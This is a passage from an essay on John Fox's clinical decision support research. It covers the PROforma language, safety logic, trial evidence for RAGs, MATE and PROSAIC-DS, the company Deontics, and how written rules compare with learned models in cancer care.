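The last condition keeps the rule from blocking the only available remedy. Other rules recommend protective measures, such as giving fluids before a drug that causes vomiting, or warn against actions that make a necessary treatment less effective. OaSiS applied some of these rules as the doctor worked. It suggested a treatment and checked any changes the doctor made.

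This first version could not represent the order of events, or the difference between what a protocol requires and what it allows. Das and his colleagues therefore experimented with a richer logic. It could label actions as safe, authorised, recommended or preferable to others, label actions or conditions as obligatory, and attach times to both actions and conditions. Suppose a patient's white cell count falls after chemotherapy. The program could treat protection against infection as obligatory, reject gentamicin as unsafe while the patient is on cisplatin, and recommend another antibiotic that the trial protocol authorises. The labels have to be separate because a drug may be safe for the patient but forbidden by the trial.

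Fox and Thomson later described a similar idea as a "guardian" function. It would monitor how people used a decision support system, flag unusual events and intervene if a decision looked inappropriate or nobody had acted on a hazard.

### Checks before use, and a doctor's approval

Most safety engineers focus on the period before a system goes into use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual method. Engineers try to identify every harm the system could cause and estimate how likely and severe each is. They change the design until the remaining risk is tolerable, verify that the system meets its specification, and set out the evidence in a document called a safety case. The method has an excellent record in aviation, where someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years without a fatal accident.

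Fox accepted nearly all of this. He and Richard Thomson recommended starting every project with a short hazard and operability study, in which a team works systematically through what could go wrong in use. The result would put the software at one of four risk levels. At the highest, the advice itself could cause serious harm, for example by recommending a drug that the patient must not take. At the lowest, even misuse would have no identifiable effect on anyone's health. For the three higher levels, they proposed a full hazard study, tests to show that the design had dealt with each hazard, and a safety case whose summary users could read inside the program. They did not want the strictest methods used everywhere, because the cost might discourage companies from making useful products.

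Legal liability was another reason for this work. Fox and Thomson had consulted risk managers at Cancer Research UK and taken independent legal advice. They knew of no court case that settled who was responsible for a program's bad advice, but they concluded that a court would almost certainly find that the supplier owed a duty of care to patients and clinicians. Many products relied on disclaimers, including one that offered the software "AS IS". The lawyers thought these gave little protection, even if users had to accept them first. Their opinion was informal, but it gave developers a practical reason to record what they had done about safety.

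Fox disagreed with the conventional approach about how much designers can foresee. He told Muehlhauser that standard hazard studies were probably good enough for household robots with a few simple behaviours. Medicine has too many combinations of patients, diseases and treatments for anyone to list them all. The general rules from RED help with this. If a new antibiotic damages the kidneys, someone only needs to record that fact, and the existing rule will warn against giving it with cisplatin.

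This is a real advantage, but the rules cover only the types of hazard their writers thought of, and they depend on someone having entered the relevant facts. A guardian function is also more software for engineers to verify, and it may interrupt doctors who know better. Hammond and colleagues worried that a highly trained clinician might find automatically generated guidance patronising. Checks during use are therefore best used in addition to checks beforehand. Fox and Thomson presented them that way, as one optional feature among many.

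Fox's systems relied on doctors to catch mistakes, but he doubted that this would last. In an article for *ERCIM News*, he described a program that advised the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital. He wrote that it could carry out its decisions without supervision with little more than a "flick of a switch". Meetings of cancer specialists are expensive, so if unsupervised software proved effective and safe, the pressure to use it would grow. A doctor's approval also gives less protection if the doctor has stopped thinking independently, and Fox told Muehlhauser that AI might deskill the professionals who have the final responsibility.

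In *From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, Fox and Khan proposed conditions for unsupervised systems. Users should be able to get an understandable reason for any recommendation or automatic action, and to change the program's assumptions and goals. PROforma makes this possible but does not ensure it. The National Health Service's online symptom checker used PROforma and could have shown the public the arguments behind its advice, but its designers chose not to, so the open format did not help users in this case. Fox and Khan could see practical reasons for that choice, such as cost and complexity.

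Fox was more doubtful about general AI. When Muehlhauser asked whether people would learn to make it safe, Fox said that guarantees might be impossible in principle, and that nobody had yet defined "safe" in computational terms. He was optimistic, but saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of even a purely medical superintelligence.

### Wrong or outdated knowledge

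The most serious objection to Fox's approach is that a precise language can state a medical error as clearly as a medical fact. If the rule in the referral plan gives the wrong age threshold, PROforma will apply it to every patient. The safety rules have the same weakness, since a program with no record that gentamicin harms the kidneys will not warn against it.

Fox and Thomson conceded that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base complete or objectively correct, because it can only represent current professional and scientific opinion. Software can find contradictions, gaps and ambiguities in it. To catch other problems, they proposed expert review, trials on standard cases and an easy way for users to report problems. An explicit format helps because a specialist who disagrees with a rule can find and change it.

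Someone still has to keep the medical knowledge in these systems current, year after year. Several of the drug facts in the 1994 paper came from a chemotherapy handbook published in 1993, and each would need checking as the evidence changed. Fox's program for COVID-19 patients reflected best practice as doctors understood it in March and April 2020, and he acknowledged how fast that knowledge was changing. His website OpenClinical.org had grown to about 600 pages by 2011, and Fox and Khan admitted that a tiny organisation could no longer keep it up to date. They suggested attaching information on sources, quality of evidence and patients' outcomes to every published knowledge base, possibly along with a safety case. This would help users spot old or doubtful material, but it would also add to the maintenance work.

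Other groups were working on the same problem. *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management* (2001) describes ATHENA, a program that advised on drugs for high blood pressure. Without relying on Fox's logic of obligations, its developers classified the errors it might cause before they deployed it, and designed its knowledge base so that expert clinicians could easily review and update it.

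### *Safe and Sound* and more recent safety work

Digital Health's 2021 tribute calls the book's treatment of AI safety "arguably more sophisticated" than anything then available. The tribute names no later work for comparison, and its authors were mourning a friend, so the claim needs checking against specific examples.

The National Academies report supports part of this case. Machine learning systems, which learn from data instead of following written rules, fit badly into established safety practice. They make statistical errors and are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. Engineers also cannot inspect a large neural network for gaps in what it has learned, whereas anyone can inspect a PROforma rule. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on a well-known image recognition test, but critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in a billion. The report also finds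 that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods and cultures and rarely talk to each other. Fox had brought the two sides of his own field together in 1990.

In other respects the report goes further than Fox's published mechanism. It treats safety as a matter of degree and rejects the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. The RED logic labels an action as safe without indicating how safe, and although Fox and Thomson did grade risk, they graded whole applications rather than individual actions. The report also covers systems that must interpret images or drive through unfamiliar streets, tasks for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules. Combining learned perception with explicit reasoning would come closest to uniting the two approaches, but the report finds that such combinations work mainly in simulations and adapt poorly to new tasks.

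*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) is closer to Fox's concerns. Liu and Liu divide clinical AI into five levels, from supplying information to managing care autonomously, and apply the levels to each task separately. In the referral plan above, a program that sends the letter once the doctor approves is at the middle level. If it sends letters without approval for each case, it moves up a level. Fox said this change would take the flick of a switch. Liu and Liu would require an "autonomy safety case" that ties the program's authority to evidence from the place where it is used, and they would suspend its actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold.

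PROforma's preconditions and abort conditions could implement part of that scheme, and the RED logic describes in more detail how a program might reason about a hazard. Liu and Liu say more about how much authority to give a program, how to make human review effective and what to do when several systems interact. The similarities are not evidence that Fox influenced Liu and Liu, since safety cases were standard in other industries before he wrote about them.

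The tribute's claim is therefore reasonable for the formal description of how a program can check its own plans for danger, but too generous for AI safety as a whole. There is little evidence about how well such checks protect patients. Hammond and colleagues wrote before OaSiS had its first field trial, and Liu and Liu say that their examples do not establish that delegated action is safe. Fox told Muehlhauser that he had naively expected AI companies to accept the same duty of care as drug companies. Most commercial products had not adopted active safety management, and he thought the industry would probably need regulation like that for medicines.

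## Clinical trials, Deontics and the rivalry with learned models

Fox claimed that patients get better care when specialists write down what they know and a computer applies it to each case. By 2020 he thought the evidence was strong. In *The CREDO stack*, he wrote that trials of PROforma software had shown better clinical decisions, with "dramatic improvements" over unaided judgment in some cases. He cited a review that found 16 trials with better results than clinicians achieved. Four studies published between 2000 and 2025 illustrate what trials of this software measured.

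### Family doctors and inherited cancer

RAGs, short for Risk Assessment in Genetics, advised general practitioners about patients with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer. The doctor built a family tree by clicking on icons, and the program classified the patient's risk as low, moderate or high. Under a national consensus, low-risk women stayed with their general practitioner, moderate-risk women went to a breast unit and high-risk women to a genetics clinic.

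In *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000) tested RAGs with 36 general practitioners in Buckinghamshire. Each doctor managed 18 invented cases: six with RAGs, six with pen and paper, and six with Cyrillic, a family-tree program designed for clinical geneticists. The order of the methods varied between doctors so that practice would not favour any one method. An expert panel had agreed the right decision for each case. The table gives the median results.

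| | RAGs | Cyrillic | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate family trees, out of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Seconds per case | 178 | 203 | 124 |

Thirty-three of the 36 doctors preferred RAGs overall. They rarely ignored its advice, and when they made a wrong decision with it, the main cause was a mistake in entering the data.

This was a large effect, but it does not show that expert rules beat statistics, because RAGs and Cyrillic both relied on the Claus model, a mathematical model of breast cancer risk based on a study of 4,730 cases. RAGs recommended where to send the patient, while Cyrillic gave the doctor a numerical risk. The doctors could not tell what to do with that number unless it was very high or very low. Their difficulty supports Fox's view that a program should help with the whole decision and not stop at a probability.

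Cyrillic was at a disadvantage because it assumed a specialist's familiarity with family trees. The pen-and-paper method was also weak, because only three of the 36 doctors had the referral guidelines to hand, though every general practitioner in the county had received them by post in 1997. Much of the benefit of RAGs may have come from showing doctors the guideline at the right moment.

Jon Emery helped to build RAGs, ran the sessions and took part in the analysis, so this was not an independent test. Fox supported the programmers and was a co-author. But the developer of Cyrillic was also a co-author, and the Cancer Research Campaign, a different charity from Fox's employer, funded the work. Emery and colleagues warned that they could not predict the program's effect on real referrals from invented cases. Emery later led a randomised trial of computer support in general practices. Emery,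 Morris and colleagues (2007) reported it, without Fox, in *The GRAIDS Trial*. The registry entry *Cluster randomised controlled trial of computer decision support* lists its main outcomes as use of the software, referrals and cost.

### Breast and prostate cancer meetings

Fox's laboratory then turned to hospital specialists. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006), Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, including Fox, gave 24 breast clinicians a program for investigating suspected breast cancer. The clinicians departed from the guideline 60 times out of a possible 120 without the program, and 16 times with it.

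MATE, the Multidisciplinary meeting Assistant and Treatment sElector, applied the approach to the weekly work of the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital. After a physician typed in a patient's details, the program ranked the possible treatments, showed the evidence for them and listed any clinical trials the patient might be able to join.

In *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (2012), Patkar, Acosta and colleagues audited 984 cases. MATE's recommendations agreed with clinical guidelines in 97% of cases and the multidisciplinary team's in 93.2%, a difference of about 37 cases. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials than the team did.

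The 97% agreement with guidelines is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program built from guidelines ought to agree with them. It mostly shows that the developers encoded the guidelines correctly. Some of the team's departures from the guidelines may have been right, for instance if a patient was too frail for the standard treatment. The extra candidates for clinical trials are better evidence of usefulness, because clinicians in a busy meeting can easily forget to check for them. The developers carried out this evaluation too, and Fox was again a co-author.

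PROSAIC-DS, a Deontics program for prostate cancer, instead aimed to find patients whose treatment was so straightforward that the multidisciplinary team didn't need to discuss them at its meeting. According to the Health Research Authority's research summary, *PROSAIC-DS*, the cost of cancer meetings in the National Health Service rose from £88 million to £159 million between 2014 and 2018. Khattak, Ruta and colleagues (2025) published the results in the urology journal *BJU International*, in *Artificial intelligence‐driven streamlining of prostate cancer multidisciplinary team recommendations*.

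The evaluation of PROSAIC-DS began with 287 past patients at King's College Hospital in London. A panel of urologists and oncologists independently reviewed the treatment recommendations to establish the right answers. PROSAIC-DS's recommendations matched the panel's in 92% of cases, while those from the hospital's original meetings matched in only 53%. The low figure for the meetings could reflect poor decisions, sketchy records or guidelines that had since changed.

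The second phase followed 416 patients at Guy's Hospital as their cases came up. In the 355 cases that could be evaluated, the program's recommendation matched the meeting's 85.6% of the time and differed for about 51 patients. Khattak and colleagues then used machine learning to derive a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, that picked out 93 patients for a shorter process. The program's recommendation matched the meeting's for 91 of them (97.8%).

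With so few patients, the true rate of disagreement could be above 7%. The tree also needs testing on new patients, because it may fit the cases it was built from better than later ones. Khattak and colleagues conclude that 33.8% of patients could bypass the meeting, but 93 is only 26% of 355, so their percentage must be of a smaller group.

Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust sponsored the study, but three of the 18 authors listed Deontics as an affiliation. The Health Research Authority summary is more cautious than the article about whether the program made meetings follow best practice more closely, and calls the research inconclusive on that point. PROSAIC-DS may therefore save specialists a good deal of time without improving treatment.

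### Fox's count of 16 trials

The main result in each of these studies was agreement with a guideline, a panel or a meeting, rather than patients' survival, relapses or side effects. Because good guidelines rest on trials that did follow patients, agreement is a useful but indirect measure of health, and a poor one where the guideline is out of date.

Fox's figure of 16 does not fill this gap. He doesn't list the trials, and he counts only those with favourable results, so we can't tell how many found no difference. His own team wrote the review he cites, as it had an earlier one, Fox, Patkar and Thomson's *Decision support for health care* (2006). The phrase "superior to that of clinicians" also blurs two kinds of result. In the RAGs study, doctors with the program did better than doctors without it, whereas the MATE audit compared the program's own recommendations with the team's, which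 can't show whether the program changed what the team did.

There is good evidence that PROforma programs can help clinicians adhere more closely to guidelines under test conditions, especially clinicians working outside their specialty. Fox's larger claim, that this improves care, is plausible but still has to be tested in trials that follow patients.

### From laboratory to routine use

PROforma reached far more people through ordinary services than through trials. The first software for writing and running PROforma guidelines was Arezzo, which the cancer charity built with the company InferMed. Book Business' *Elsevier Acquires InferMed, Provider of Clinical Decision Support Technology* dates InferMed's launch as a joint venture with the charity to 1999. Companies House's *Company Overview for INFERMED LIMITED (02621844)* gives 1991 as the year of incorporation, so the venture probably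 took over an existing company. InferMed also sold MACRO, a system for collecting data in clinical trials. The publisher Elsevier bought the business, and the company was dissolved in August 2018.

In a comment under the Digital Health tribute, the software company owner who had worked with Fox since 1990 and helped to launch InferMed named two large deployments. NHS Direct, a national health advice service, used symptom checkers in millions of consultations over more than five years. In New Zealand, general practitioners had used decision support from the Best Practice Advocacy Centre more than three million times since 2005. These figures come from a business partner and measure use rather than benefit. If they are roughly right, PROforma was reliable enough for a national service.

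On Fox's website OpenClinical, authors write a guideline as a small PROforma model, which he called a "publet", and others can run, criticise and adapt it. According to OpenClinical, the first release of its library had more than 50 examples. The site's terms forbid using these models in a way that might affect a patient's care, except under an ethically approved protocol. This precaution is sensible, but it means the library is still a resource for research and training.

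The COVID-19 pandemic tested how fast the method could work. Fox, by then retired, and his collaborators turned guidance from March and April 2020 into a model called Pathfinder, which covered diagnosis, the choice of tests, the likely course of the illness and treatment. According to the University of Oxford's *Knowledge engineering for patient care* (2020), a demonstration was online by June. So writing medical knowledge by hand need not take years, at least for one disease and an experienced team. But Fox acknowledged that nobody had tried Pathfinder in clinical practice. Deontics had built a separate program for assessing COVID-19 patients, and he reported that a large Liverpool hospital was using it routinely in its emergency department.

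### Deontics

Two companies have had the name Deontics Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEONTICS2 LIMITED (07105368)* shows that the first dates from 15 December 2009. The present company began on 19 November 2013 as Deontics1 Ltd, according to Companies House, and took over the name on 13 January 2014. The older company became Deontics2 the same day and was dissolved in 2016. The switch may have been preparation for new investors, who arrived in the summer of 2014.

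Digital Health describes Fox as a founder of Deontics and the company as a spin-out from Oxford, University College London's business arm and Cancer Research UK. Guy Wood-Gush, the chief executive, was the only director appointed on the day the present company was incorporated. Fox and John McMonigall joined the board on the same day in August 2014. McMonigall, a former head of technology investments at the private equity firm Apax Partners, became chairman. Companies House's *People for DEONTICS LIMITED (08782234)* shows that Fox, Wood-Gush and McMonigall each held between 25% and 50% of the voting rights from April 2016. Wood-Gush's share fell below 25% in July 2020 and Fox's in December 2020, the month he left the board.

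Oxford University Innovation's *Isis spinout’s software aims to fix healthcare postcode lottery* (2014) announced that Deontics had secured £700,000 from wealthy individuals, including McMonigall. It said Fox and his team had invented and refined the technology "over ten years" at Oxford's engineering department, and the trade publication Global Venturing repeated the ten-year figure. That figure cannot be right, because Fox had moved to Oxford only seven years earlier. PROforma also predated his move, with roots in the charity's work of the late 1980s and a published standard by 2003.

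The most likely explanation is that Oxford's commercialisation office credited the university with all of the software's recent development, including the last few years in London. The office's notice lists Cancer Research UK, University College London and the Royal Free Charity among the funders. The technology became a business at Oxford, but the language and its theory came from the cancer charity.

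The notice also says that a Deontics system had helped manage thousands of breast cancer patients at the Royal Free and had been "shown to increase compliance" with guidelines. The MATE audit compared the program's recommendations with the team's, which does not quite establish that compliance increased. According to Oxford University Innovation, a large, unnamed American hospital chain was installing the software. Deontics had also made a thyroid nodule system for the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists and was working on diabetes.

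Later descriptions of the business come mostly from the company or from profiles that repeat its claims. Wellfound's *Deontics careers* lists applications for breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer meetings. According to the SP-Edge company profile, about 2,500 medical practices with 16 million patients were using the Deontics engine in August 2022. Deontics became a partner of DXS International, a healthcare information company, that same month, so the total may include practices reached through DXS.

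Deontics is a very small company, according to its accounts. Endole's *Deontics Limited*, which draws on company filings, reports that it had ten employees at the end of 2024 and £91,420 in the bank, half its cash a year earlier. Net assets had fallen by 90%, to £30,340. Deontics issued new shares in March 2025 and appointed a new director, Giles Chamberlin, that October. It was still active in 2026 and had filed accounts for 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Deontics Limited*. In its entry in the government's catalogue for public-sector buyers, the Digital Marketplace's *DEONTICS LIMITED*, the company describes its engine as "powered by knowledge and data", a broader pitch than Fox's written expertise alone.

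### Written rules and learned models

Deontics now competes with software that learns from data, a rivalry older than today's chatbots. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer software, pooled 18 studies and found about 73% agreement between doctors and Watson for Oncology, IBM's treatment adviser. That figure includes cases where Watson listed the doctors' treatment only "for consideration". PROSAIC-DS did better at Guy's, but it covered one cancer at one hospital, so the two percentages are not fairly comparable.

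*A machine learning algorithm for automatic tumour board recommendations* (2025) describes a learned model for prostate cancer meetings, which many countries call tumour boards. It presents the model as a proof of concept that needs more work before clinical use, including data from more hospitals and continuous updates as guidelines change.

Language models have made it easier to build clinical decision aids. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid* (Gabriel, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a custom version of ChatGPT for meetings about brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the prostate. The group used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant passages in a set of documents before it answers. They had earlier found that ChatGPT's treatment recommendations agreed perfectly with European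 urology guidelines. The new study used ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by 2026, so it probably understates what current systems can do. All four authors were clinicians or worked in hospitals, and building a tool of this kind does not require them to learn a language like PROforma.

Accuracy on standard cases is therefore no longer a strong argument for writing rules by hand. A better argument is that a doctor can trace a PROforma recommendation back to the rule and the guideline behind it. A language model with retrieval can also quote the guideline it looked up, but its advice may not follow from that guideline.

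Explicit rules are also easier to correct. If a guideline changes the age limit for a treatment, someone can edit one rule and test it on cases near the limit. Retraining a model or rewriting its instructions may change its answers in cases unrelated to age.

A model that learns from past decisions may also learn the mistakes in them. At King's, the expert panel agreed with only 53% of the meetings' recorded recommendations. A model trained to imitate those records could predict the meetings' recommendations very well and still give advice the panel would reject.

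The main argument for learned models is that they take less work to update and use. Researchers presented more than 7,000 studies at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting, according to *Oncology needs living evidence, not more AI summaries* (Forsythe, 2026). Few of them will change a guideline, but someone has to work out which ones. Deontics has ten employees and says it covers four major cancers. A language model can read new papers in minutes, as well as doctors' letters and scan reports as they stand. A physician had to type the data into MATE, and typing errors were the main source of wrong decisions with RAGs.

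Forsythe wants AI to keep the evidence current, with qualified experts in control and every conclusion traceable to its source. *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Matches Expert Algorithms in Cancer* (2026) suggests how this might work with written rules. In that experiment, an AI system updated decision pathways for pain, fatigue and depression in cancer patients, and the results closely matched the experts' recommendations. The system's errors were omissions rather than unsafe advice.

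A missing step can still be dangerous. For example, a pain pathway that leaves out a check on the patient's kidneys could lead to a dangerous prescription. A reviewer may also overlook a missing step more easily than a wrong one. But if the AI produces an explicit pathway, an expert can compare it line by line with the previous version before any patient is affected, and the program that doctors use can still show its reasons. PROSAIC-DS already combines the two approaches differently. It uses written rules to recommend the treatment and a learned decision tree to choose which patients can skip the meeting.
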